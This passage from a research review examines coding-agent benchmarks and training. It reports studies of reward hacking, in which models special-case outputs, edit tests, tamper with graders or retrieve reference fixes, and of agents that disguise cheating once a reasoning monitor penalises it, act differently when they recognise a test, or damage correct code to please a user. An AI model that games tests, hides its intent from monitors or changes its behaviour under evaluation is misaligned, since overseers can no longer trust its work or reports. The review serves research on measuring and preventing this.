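Disguised names could also make code harder to understand for an agent that had never seen it. To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) whether or not the names were disguised, and disguising them increased its actions by only 8%. This supports the memory explanation, but not strongly, because a drop in proportion to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks.

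OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites similar evidence as one of two reasons for dropping the benchmark. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

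GPT-5.2 is also the model that scored 71.8% while writing almost no tests. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2 points of the benchmark, so memorization could explain part of that score and part of why telling the model to write tests didn't raise it. Memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 4.5 had also memorized fixes and still wrote tests in most tasks.

### Faulty tests

OpenAI's other reason is that some of the tests are flawed. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the benchmark. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue didn't specify. For example, one task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that gives the function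 another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the issue didn't describe. On such tasks, an agent can find and fix the cause and still get a reward of 0, while an agent that remembers the human fix can pass.

Other tests are too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The original tests had accepted 44% of the agent's patches that failed by the stricter standard, which is close to the 50% assumed in the theoretical example of weak tests.

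A simple formula shows how these problems combine. Suppose an agent solves a share m of tasks from memory however it works, fails a share n however it works because the tests are unfair, and faces tests that accept a share w of wrong patches on the rest. Then:

measured gap = (1 − m − n)(1 − w) × true gap

Chen, Yang and colleagues found that models could recall the actual patch or tests for more than 18% of tasks, so let m be 0.18. With n = 0.16 and w = 0.44, the measured gap is 0.66 × 0.56, or about 37%, of the true gap. An agent that would fix 20% more bugs by investigating would score only about 7 points higher. This estimate is rough because the inputs come from different models and the categories may overlap.

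Moving to another benchmark doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found less memorization. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. For 9.4% of all tasks, the main fault human reviewers chose most often was tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The results for *SWE-Doctor* and DeskCheck come from this benchmark, so their measured gains may also differ from the true ones.

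### What gaps of this size would teach

For Kimi K2 Thinking, writing tests was associated with a pass rate 2.6 points higher and 16.6 more model calls per task. By the break-even condition from the theory, a penalty of more than 0.0016 per call would make training favor the version without tests. For DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner, the increases were 1.8 points and 11.4 calls, which give almost the same threshold. The penalty Golubev and colleagues used in their second stage, about 0.014 per turn, is nearly nine times as high. Under such a penalty, an agent with Kimi's results would learn to stop writing tests, even if the tests help slightly.

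Without a penalty, the reward would favor writing tests, but only weakly. A gap of 2.6 points would not reach twice its standard error until there were about 2,800 attempts of each kind. Training could easily leave a habit like this almost unchanged, or change it for unrelated reasons.

The same reasoning may explain why the agent that Du and colleagues trained began to read much more before its first edit but still seldom reproduced the failure. An agent can't write a useful patch without finding the right code, so a pass-or-fail reward encourages reading. The reward encourages reproducing the failure much less if agents often pass without doing so and the reproduction tests they write are often wrong.

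These estimates come from giving new instructions to models that had already been trained. A model that practiced reproducing bugs during training might write better tests and gain more from them, while a model trained without such tests might get even better at working without them. The gap should also be larger on unfamiliar code with strict tests, and on tasks where the agent may have to conclude that nothing needs changing, which SWE-bench doesn't include.

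## Experiments in which the right answer is to change nothing

Maintainers of real projects, unlike agents on SWE-bench, also receive reports of bugs that are already fixed. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, cite an earlier finding that duplicates can make up to 49% of bug reports. They gave agents reports of bugs that were already fixed, and the agents often changed the code anyway.

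### Two hundred bugs that are already fixed

Researchers at ETH Zurich and the software company LogicStar built a benchmark, FixedBench, from 200 random tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They applied the human-written fix to each repository and then gave the agent the original issue. In the main setting, the fix is the latest commit (recorded change) in the project's history, and the agent can run the project's code. The agent can therefore find out that the issue is already fixed by trying to trigger the fault or by reading the history.

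Gloaguen and colleagues count an agent as abstaining if its final patch leaves the working code unchanged. They ignore changes to tests, documentation and comments, so an agent may add a test for the old bug and still count as abstaining. However, a harmless extra check counts as an edit, and under the published rules a leftover script called `reproduce.py` would too.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested five models, each in its developer's own scaffold: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B. Given only the issue text, the models made needless edits in 35% to 65% of tasks. The researchers call this an action bias, a tendency to make changes when none are needed. Remembering the human fix inflates scores on the ordinary benchmark, but it doesn't give an agent a patch to submit here, because the correct patch is empty.

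The agents did somewhat better when the evidence was easier to find. When the repository also contained a test for the fixed bug, Sonnet 4.6 abstained in 72.7% of tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 70.0%, up from 65.0% and 60.5%. Without the history and a working environment, the rates fell to 50.0% and 52.5%.

### Four ways of asking

Gloaguen and colleagues gave these two models the same 200 tasks under four prompts. The table shows how often each model correctly abstained.

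| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue text alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it, or change nothing if it is absent | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Asking the models to reproduce the issue made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Only explicit permission to abstain helped, and it didn't make the models noticeably worse at fixing real bugs. Sonnet solved 72.5% of the ordinary versions of the tasks with that prompt and 72.0% with the issue alone, while GPT-5.4 mini solved 65.5% and 60.8%.

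The reproduction prompt, however, also tells the agent to "fix the issue", so it doesn't test the effect of reproduction alone. An agent that follows it literally has to edit something. GPT-5.4 mini's 47.5% lies between its results for the plain issue and for the direct order to edit, so the order to fix may have outweighed any benefit from trying to reproduce the bug. By contrast, the last prompt tells the agent that the bug may be absent, so some of the improvement comes from a hint that a real bug report wouldn't contain.

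### Recognizing that the bug is gone, and acting on it

To see why the prompts had such different effects, Gloaguen and colleagues read 50 of Sonnet's trajectories, defined ten kinds of behavior, and had GPT-5.4 label the trajectories.

| Prompt | Tried to reproduce before editing | Recognized that the bug was fixed | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue text alone | 42.5% | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| Reproduce, then fix | 70.0% | 79.5% | 65.5% |
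| Reproduce, then fix or change nothing | 81.5% | 81.0% | 80.5% |

Telling Sonnet to reproduce the bug and then fix it led it to investigate more. It recognized that the bug was gone more often, by 11.5 percentage points, but abstained from editing only half a point more often. Permission to abstain then raised abstention by 15 points, although Sonnet recognized that the bug was gone hardly more often than before. Under the reproduce-then-fix prompt, it recognized this in 79.5% of attempts but left the code alone in only 65.5%. In at least 14% of attempts, then, Sonnet recognized that the bug was gone and edited anyway, which better investigation alone would not prevent.

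When Sonnet was given only the issue, its needless edits came more often from failing to recognize the fix than from editing despite recognizing it. It recognized the fix in 90.8% of the attempts in which it abstained and in 25.7% of those in which it edited, so it hadn't recognized the fix in about 52 of its 70 needless edits. The 52 is probably too high, because GPT-5.4 labeled the attempts without seeing Sonnet's private reasoning, and in a comparison with human labels it missed a quarter of the behaviors that people had marked.

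Investigating was associated with better decisions. By the same calculation, Sonnet abstained in about 75% of the attempts in which it tried to reproduce the bug before editing, and in 57% of the others. The association was stronger for reading the history. Sonnet abstained in 79% of the attempts in which it did this and in about half of the others.

About half of the attempts that ended in abstention skipped reproduction, and in many of those Sonnet may have learned about the fix from the history. The 42.5% in the table therefore doesn't mean that Sonnet edited first in the other 57.5% of attempts.

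Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest made little difference. Abstention rose from 61.5% to 65.8%, which isn't statistically significant. In the main experiment, abstention was 60.5% at the highest setting with the same prompt, so two measurements of the same condition differed by 5.3 points, more than the 4.3-point rise between settings.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment with eight models, found a similar gap between evidence and action. The researchers made repair tasks impossible to finish without outside help, for example by making the source files read-only. In 98.6% of these runs, the agent gathered enough evidence to conclude that it needed help, usually within about eight steps. It then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued until a limit ended them. When the scaffold offered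 a tool for asking a human for help, with instructions to use it for such problems, the share of runs that reached a limit fell to 6.7%.

The same study includes tasks in which the reported bug is already absent. On these tasks, the new tool raised the share of correct responses by only 0.7 points, which isn't significant. This makes sense, because agents were told to use the tool for infrastructure problems and were given no new reason to report a missing bug. Permission to stop seems to help when it covers the agent's situation.

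### Partly fixed code

An agent could score perfectly on FixedBench by never editing anything. To check whether agents wrongly abstain when an edit is needed, Gloaguen and colleagues prepared 150 cases in which an earlier fix was incomplete or wrong. They had a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, attempt each issue, kept the patches that failed the tests, and applied them before the tested agent started.

| Model | Prompt | Abstained on fixed code (correct) | Abstained on partly fixed code (wrong) | Solved partly fixed code |
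|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Issue alone | 65.0% | 70.7% | 8.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Fix or change nothing | 80.5% | 81.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Issue alone | 60.5% | 77.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Fix or change nothing | 88.5% | 93.6% | 2.9% |

Both models left broken code alone at least as often as they left correct code alone. The prompt that worked well on fixed code made them more reluctant to edit in general, with no sign that they got better at telling when an edit was needed. The comparison is imperfect because the partly fixed cases come only from tasks that GPT-5 nano failed. Testing the agents on fully fixed versions of the same 150 tasks would be fairer.

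When the agents edited partly fixed code, they succeeded about as often as they did from the original code. Given only the issue, Sonnet edited the partly fixed code in 29.3% of cases and solved 8.7%, so about 30% of its edits worked. Starting from the original buggy code, it solved 27.3% of the same tasks. For GPT-5.4 mini, 23% of edits worked, and it solved 24.4% of the tasks from the original code. Unless the agents chose to edit mainly in the easier cases, nearly all of the drop in solved tasks came from agents deciding that the work was finished.

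Reproducing the issue can encourage this mistake. If a partial fix handles the example in the issue but fails on other inputs, an agent that runs only that example sees nothing wrong.

Newer models make the same error on longer tasks. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 states left by agents that had declared their work complete although it failed the hidden tests. They then gave five other models the original request and the unfinished work, with no warning that anything was wrong. On tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, the models succeeded 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points less often than when they started the same tasks from scratch.

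Depending on the model, 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed DeepSWE runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. In one task, the agent inspected the earlier changes, ran the package's tests and submitted without changing a file. When it started from scratch, the same agent passed the 11 hidden tests that this submission failed. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, meaning that agents judge what remains to be done from the earlier work instead of checking that work against the request. Faults in the inherited work were hard to find because the typical DeepSWE starting state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests.

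These agents had investigated at least a little and had concluded from the existing tests that the code was fine. A check protects against both needless edits and missed repairs only if it covers the requested behavior.

A separate investigation stage might help agents recognize when to change nothing. In November 2026, LogicStar reported a small test in which a read-only investigation, before any coding, decided whether a ticket should go ahead. It held back 7 of 9 requests that an author had already declined and approved 9 of 10 wanted changes, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything. However, nineteen tickets are too few for a reliable estimate, and declined requests differ from fixed bugs.

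### Questions answered with edits

Editing is also the wrong response when a developer only wants to understand the code. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 questions from GitHub Discussions, where users ask how a project works or how to configure it. Twenty models explored the repositories in Claude Code and wrote answers. Another model graded each one against a checklist of facts from the answer the developers had accepted.

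Yang and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Flash sort the answers that scored below 60% into five types of failure. One type, "edit bias", covers answers that propose new code or settings instead of explaining the existing system. It accounted for 10.4% of GPT-5.2's failures, 13.0% of a Claude model's and 24.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's. On average, misreading the relevant code (32.7%) and giving a shallow explanation (28.2%) were more common.

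These figures are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often a model answers a question with an edit. The sorting model also had to assign each answer a single type, although an answer can be both shallow and too quick to propose code. Yang and colleagues hand-checked the answers it had labeled as edit bias, which removes false positives but doesn't find cases it missed.

Their main example is a poor illustration of needless editing, because the accepted answer also changes the code. A user asks whether it is possible to add a setting for where a program saves its logs, because the program crashes on Windows when it tries to create a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), which requires special permission. GPT-5.2 explains how to add the setting, but the program would still crash. The accepted answer replaces the link with an ordinary copy of the file. GPT-5.2's mistake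 was to implement the user's suggestion without diagnosing the crash.

### Did training on patches cause the needless edits?

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the action bias comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. Their research group, ETH SRI Lab, says more strongly on its blog that models were rewarded "for producing patches, not for concluding that none are required".

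This explanation fits both how developers build training tasks and the effect of the prompts. If a model has learned that success means submitting a patch, telling it that an empty patch also counts as success should help more than telling it to investigate. But Gloaguen and colleagues tested only finished models, so they can't show that these models edited less before training. A direct test would be fairly easy, because Together AI's DeepSWE agent and the model it started from are both public. Running both on FixedBench would show whether abstention fell during training on test results.

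The partly fixed cases don't fit the explanation well. A model that had simply learned to produce patches should have produced them in these cases too, but when given only the issue, both models abstained in more than 70% of cases.

Deference to the user is a rival explanation. A bug report presupposes that there is a bug, and an agent may go along with that premise even after finding evidence against it. Gloaguen and colleagues raise this possibility and call it "task-level sycophancy". A related experiment by ETH SRI Lab, which used a different set of tasks and models, gives it some support. The models' success at leaving fixed code alone followed their scores on BullshitBench, which measures whether a model pushes back against nonsensical requests, and not their scores on SWE-bench.

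Two other experiments put more pressure on models to edit. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated developer asked five models up to ten times to refactor (reorganize without changing behavior) small, clean programs. The models left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns, although most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the algorithm programs, after about three turns on average, but when the requests continued it went on to change 6.7 times as many lines as the original program contained. More reasoning effort didn't help in this experiment either.

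Jiang and colleagues also report that models often edit in turns where they say no change is needed, in up to 71.7% of those turns for Opus 4.8. This figure is doubtful because it depends on a keyword search that can't distinguish a contradiction from a reply such as "I simplified the loop, and no further changes are needed". The experiment is also a weaker test of deference than FixedBench, because the user's repeated requests for refactoring are requests for edits and contain no false claim.

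*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a false premise. Agents started with correct work and then received a message that wrongly blamed it for a problem. They couldn't check the accusation, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for evidence. Across 14 models, agents damaged correct work in up to 60% of runs. In one case, an agent recognized that removing a security certificate's configuration would disable a website's encrypted connections, and removed it anyway. Stronger models often did such damage after finding the evidence that supported the original work.

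If deference is the cause, it may not come from training on test results. Researchers usually trace sycophancy to training on human ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with the user. Many finished models have had both kinds of training, and FixedBench can't separate their effects.

Deference doesn't easily explain the partly fixed cases either, because the user is right that the bug exists and the agents still tend to leave it. They may instead be trusting code that looks finished. The results of *SWE-Touch* also suggest this. In this experiment, a simulated user changes the code during the agent's work in a way that conflicts with the task. The code change caused the drop in performance and the user's accompanying message did not, so deference may not be why agents kept the conflicting code in 63.3% of failed runs. The agents apparently failed to inspect and test the changed code.

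A general tendency to edit should also produce unneeded changes in ordinary patches. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful attempts by 18 recent models, undoing each block of changes separately and rerunning the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, about 11% of the blocks in an average model patch could be undone individually with the tests still passing, compared with about 14% for the human developers' patches on the same tasks. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers did.

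The comparison with developers depends on what counts as needed. When Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if undoing it changed the program's behavior in the same way as the developers' fix, the developers scored 4.5 points higher than the agents. By either measure, most of the code these agents write is useful when there is a real bug to fix. Their action bias seems to affect mainly whether they edit at all.

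## Passing the tests without fixing the bug: special-casing and other shortcuts

An agent that guesses can produce a real fix. It can also earn the reward while the bug remains, for example by writing code that returns the exact values the tests expect, or by removing validation code, as LinkedIn's build-repair agent did. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Any shortcut that passes the tests reduces the incentive to find the cause of a bug. But an agent can cheat without skipping investigation, and vice versa.

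### Cheating with and without a diagnosis

In the invented example of the missing order, the loading code drops the tenth order when a file lacks a final line break. An agent that can see the test could special-case it by writing code that recognizes the test's file and adds the missing order. The test would pass, but real users would still lose orders.

The agent might special-case immediately, after reading only the test. Or it might do so only after reproducing the fault, tracing it to the right line, trying a general repair, and seeing another test break. Both attempts earn a reward of 1, as does the agent in the first version of the example, which actually fixed the paging function after barely looking at it.

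Counting what an agent reads before its first edit therefore can't detect cheating, and a cheating rate is weak evidence of how much the agent investigated. Some shortcuts look like investigation. For example, an agent that searches the project's history for the fix a human wrote runs many reading and searching commands before editing.

The available shortcuts depend on what the agent can see. SWE-bench hides the fail-to-pass tests, so an agent can't hard-code the values they expect unless the tests leak or the agent remembers them. It can still tailor its patch to the tests already in the repository, or look for a copy of the answer.

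### Developers' reports, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to late 2026

Anthropic described special-casing in its February 2025 system card, a report on the abilities and risks of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In coding tools, the model occasionally wrote code that returned the values a test expected instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes it changed the test to match its code. Anthropic calls the behavior infrequent in normal use but gives no rate.

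The model typically began by trying several general solutions, running the tests and debugging the failures. It special-cased only after repeated failures, often with a code comment acknowledging the special case. This is nearly the opposite of editing before investigating, because the model had already gathered a lot of evidence about the fault by the time it special-cased.

Anthropic attributes the habit to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Its automated classifiers found the pattern in training transcripts, which user testing had missed. This makes the attribution more credible than an outsider's guess, although the card doesn't compare the model with one trained differently. Anthropic advises developers to watch for long cycles of editing and testing a single file, which would catch an agent whose attempts at a real fix keep failing.

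Later reports measure cheating with tasks that nobody can complete honestly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included such tasks, and the company later corrected the figures it first published for them. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, puts that model's hacking rate on impossible coding problems at 37.5%, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to hack. Both rates were lower than those of earlier models.

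The rates for the newest models are lower still, but harder to interpret. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports results from an unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one environment, however, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

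The post calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. If they hold up, a low rate on an obvious test could partly reflect the model recognizing the test. Anthropic's own audits point to the same problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of audit transcripts showed the model treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. These audits cover behavior in general, and cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changes what the model does.

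### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a controlled test of whether agents put passing the tests above the task they were given. It uses 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with tests that a language model altered to contradict the task. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong, and in the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same input. Agents could read and edit the tests, but were told to leave them alone and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any pass therefore counts as cheating.

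GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. The second figure is the more reliable measure of cheating, because no reasonable reading of an issue can satisfy tests that contradict each other. In the one-off tasks, Zhong and colleagues checked that the human fix fails each altered test, but issues often leave details open, and an agent might reasonably take a missing detail from the test.

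On the conflicting tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased, changed what counts as equal in a comparison, or wrote code that returned different outputs for the same input depending on what had happened earlier. An agent has to study the tests closely to do this, so these attempts may have involved a lot of investigation of the tests rather than the bug.

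Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating much more on short programming problems than on SWE-bench tasks. Its cheating rate on the conflicting short problems was 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest. On the SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt only lowered the rate from 66% to 54%. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38%, which fits Anthropic's observation that models cheat after failing.

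ImpossibleBench tests finished models, so it can't show where the habit came from. Its one hint about training is that most models cheated more in scaffolds with a full set of tools. Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models mainly in such scaffolds.

### What agents learn when answers leak

Du and colleagues found more direct evidence in training runs. Before they added defenses to their training system, agents read the repository's history at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%, edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%, and downloaded the reference fix at a rate of 1.9%. An agent may read the history for reasons other than cheating. In about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the grader itself applied the human fix by mistake, so the result depended little on the agent's work.

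*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares how often such behaviors occur with how often the attempts succeed. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, used a program to review its Qwen-Turbo model's attempts at training tasks. The team had already removed later changes from the repositories' histories and disabled network access where a task didn't need it. On average, 60.0% of the attempts succeeded.

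| Behavior | Share of attempts | Solved | Difference from average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Tailoring the patch to the grader | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Tampering with the grading program | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| Looking up an outside fix | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |
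| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |

Agents rarely retrieved a copy of the solution, such as the original pull request, but the runs in which they did had the highest success rate. Under the two-strategy model, a 12-point gap would be a much stronger incentive than the 2.6 points that Kimi K2 Thinking lost when researchers told it not to write tests.

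The table shows only associations, and the tasks probably differ across behaviors. If agents tamper with the grader mainly after honest attempts have failed, tampering will be associated with low success even if it helps. A behavior can also contribute to many rewards without raising the average. Only about 5% of successful attempts retrieved a solution, while about 26% fitted the patch to visible tests.

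The Qwen team then trained the model once with the test result alone and once with an added monitor. The monitor read the commands, file accesses and network requests in each attempt and penalized those that matched known shortcuts. The team kept reviewing new attempts during training and added new shortcuts to the monitor's list.

| SWE-bench Verified | Test result only | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
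| Passed the tests | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 41.4% | 0.7% |

The first agent looked better on test results alone, but more than half of its passes involved a flagged shortcut. The other two benchmarks showed the same pattern. On average across all three, the first agent solved 40.2% of tasks without a shortcut, compared with 60.5% for the second.

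In the run without a monitor, the agent's rate of success without shortcuts fell sharply late in training, although its pass rate could stay high. This is the clearest evidence that a test-based reward can displace ordinary debugging. The agent searched for the answer instead, which is a different failure from editing without investigating first.

The comparison has two weaknesses. An agent that looked up the fix might have solved the task anyway, so the drop in honest passes may not reflect a drop in ability. The same monitor was also used to train and score the second agent, so any shortcuts the agent learned that the monitor doesn't detect would count as honest work.

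### Do hard bugs or easy bugs invite more cheating?

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, argue that models learn shortcuts earliest on hard tasks, where they rarely find honest solutions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 small repositories with deliberately exploitable tests. Without a defense against cheating, it emerged 2.4 times faster on tasks the model had initially solved at most 6% of the time than on tasks it had initially solved more than 35% of the time.

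When training scores each attempt against others at the same task, cheating may be the only behavior it reinforces on a hard task. For example, if one of 16 attempts passes by cheating and the other 15 fail, the cheating attempt's advantage is 3.9 after the usual division by the standard deviation of the rewards. If eight of the others pass honestly, all nine passing attempts get an advantage of only 0.9.

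By the last ten training steps, the model was cheating in about 66% of attempts. On new tasks with the same kinds of weakness, the trained model cheated in 83% of attempts and solved 9.5% honestly, hardly more than the 9.1% it had solved before reinforcement learning.

This supports the claim about hard tasks, but only in a narrow setting. Lu and colleagues had first taught the model to imitate 11,000 attempts, 3,000 of which involved cheating, so it didn't have to discover cheating. The model also wrote each edit in a single turn, so it couldn't run a test, read the result and look further. The experiment therefore shows how the reward strengthens a shortcut, but not whether an agent stops investigating.

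In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that were easy in their original form. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a cheating agent needs time to understand a complicated repository and task.

The two results are compatible. ImpossibleBench removes the honest solution from every task, so its results depend on how easily an already trained model can get the tests to pass at all. Lu and colleagues measured how soon training reinforces a shortcut when honest solutions are also available. The worst case would be a hard bug in a repository with an easy exploit, because the agent would learn to use the exploit on tasks that could have taught it to diagnose bugs.

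### Defenses against shortcuts

The simplest defense is to limit access to the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid them, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from changing the tests, though agents could still cheat in other ways. Hiding the tests also means the agent has to reproduce the bug itself.

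Zhong and colleagues also let agents stop and flag a task for a human. On the conflicting tasks, this lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Allowing agents to leave the code unchanged had a similar effect when the reported bug had already been fixed. In both cases, some of the bad behavior seems to come from agents having no acceptable way to finish without a passing patch.

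Penalties are harder to get right. Lu and colleagues used a second language model to monitor the agent's reasoning and code, and canceled the reward when the monitor flagged suspected cheating. The agent cheated about as much as before but described it differently, for instance by presenting its use of leaked test data as a way to speed up the program. The share of passing attempts whose code matched the stated reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%. Lu and colleagues cite Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, on the danger of teaching a model to hide its intent.

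When the monitor was given only the code, without reasoning or comments, cheating almost disappeared. But the monitor now flagged 5.6% of valid solutions as cheating, and it penalized roughly 86 of them for every real exploit it caught. Removing suspicious tasks from training left only 5 of the 256 tasks by step 55, and the agent cheated even more than it did without a defense.

Lu and colleagues' own method leaves the reward for the cheating attempt unchanged and repairs the tests or the files around them. It adopts a repair only if the exploit now fails and known good solutions still pass. With this method, cheating fell to 0.06% of training attempts, and the model honestly solved 46.7% of new tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 21.7% without a defense. A penalty based on running the code in a clean environment also nearly eliminated cheating, but the model solved only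 38.3% of new tasks by the same measure, partly because correct solutions that ran too slowly received zero reward.

### Git history as a leak and as evidence

Most software projects record their changes with a program called Git. Unless the researchers who build a training task remove the later changes from this history, an agent can find the human fix there and copy it without learning anything about the bug.

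The older part of the history is legitimate evidence that programmers use all the time. It shows who last changed a line, when, and often why. In the example of the missing order, it might show that somebody added the `[:-1]` to discard the empty piece after a final line break. The agent would then understand the fault and know that simply deleting the `[:-1]` would break files that do end with a line break. A programmer who knows that a feature once worked can also find the change that broke it by testing older versions, halving the range each time. Searching 1,000 changes this way takes about ten tests.

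Defenses differ in how much of the repository's history they remove. The Qwen team deleted only the changes made after the date of the original pull request, which hides the answer but keeps the older history. Du and colleagues collapsed the whole history into a single commit while the agent worked, then restored it for grading. This protects better against leaks, but it also stops the agent from using the history legitimately.

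An agent trained without a repository's history never gets a reward for consulting it, so it may not learn the habit or may lose it. A penalty could have a stronger effect. The Qwen team's monitor looks for agents that query specific changes or use repository records that might expose the fix. If it sometimes penalizes an agent for tracing where a fault came from, the agent could learn to avoid the history, even in real projects where there is no answer to leak. This side effect is an inference from how the defenses work, and testing it would require training the same model with and without the older history.

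The available results are only indirect evidence. Agents that Du and colleagues trained without the history still got better at finding the right code. The share of SWE-bench Verified attempts that edited the wrong file fell from 6.4% to 3.0% during training. The share that edited the right file but didn't fix the issue fell proportionally less, from 26.2% to 21.8%. Knowing why a line was written might help most in those cases.

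In the experiments with bugs that were already fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided correctly more often when it read the history, but that history contained the fix, and finding the fix was the right thing to do. The Qwen team's attempts are closer to ordinary repair because the history held only older changes. Agents searched it in 21% of attempts, and those attempts succeeded slightly less often than average. Old changes may seldom help, or agents may turn to them when a bug is hard.

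## Training experiments that reward steps as well as results

Developers can reward investigation directly by adding a process reward, which scores an agent's steps, to the outcome reward from tests. Several teams have trained coding agents this way, and most report higher success rates. It is much less clear that their agents investigate more before editing. In a comparison of how much agents read before their first edit, the process reward made almost no difference. In another experiment, a carelessly designed reward for steps produced an agent that searched until it ran out of turns and fixed nothing.

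### Fixed bonuses for good steps

The simplest process reward is a fixed bonus for each desirable step. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model limited to 15 turns per task. A turn could earn up to 0.4: 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.1 for a tool call that ran without error, and 0.2 for using the shell, the editor or the submit command. The outcome reward was 10 for a patch that passed, 0 for one that failed, −1 for submitting without changing anything, and −2 for never submitting.

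This model almost never solved a task, so it almost never earned the reward of 10. It could earn 5 × 0.4 = 2 by submitting a failing patch after five turns, or 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4 by running 15 harmless shell commands and never submitting. Over 100 training steps with these rewards simply added together, the share of SWE-bench Verified attempts that ended in a submission fell from 47.6% to 1.4%. The agent repeatedly ran `grep`, a command that searches files for text, until its turns ran out, so counting searches before the first edit would have overstated how thoroughly it investigated.

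Sun and colleagues prevented the collapse by "gating" the bonuses, so that they counted only if the agent submitted a patch that changed something. The submission rate rose to 93.8% after 75 training steps. But the agent solved only 0.2% of tasks, the same as before reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that gated bonuses improve debugging. Cui and colleagues later applied the method to a much stronger model, which solved 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified with gated bonuses and 58.2% with ordinary outcome-based training.

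### Rewarding changes in a progress score

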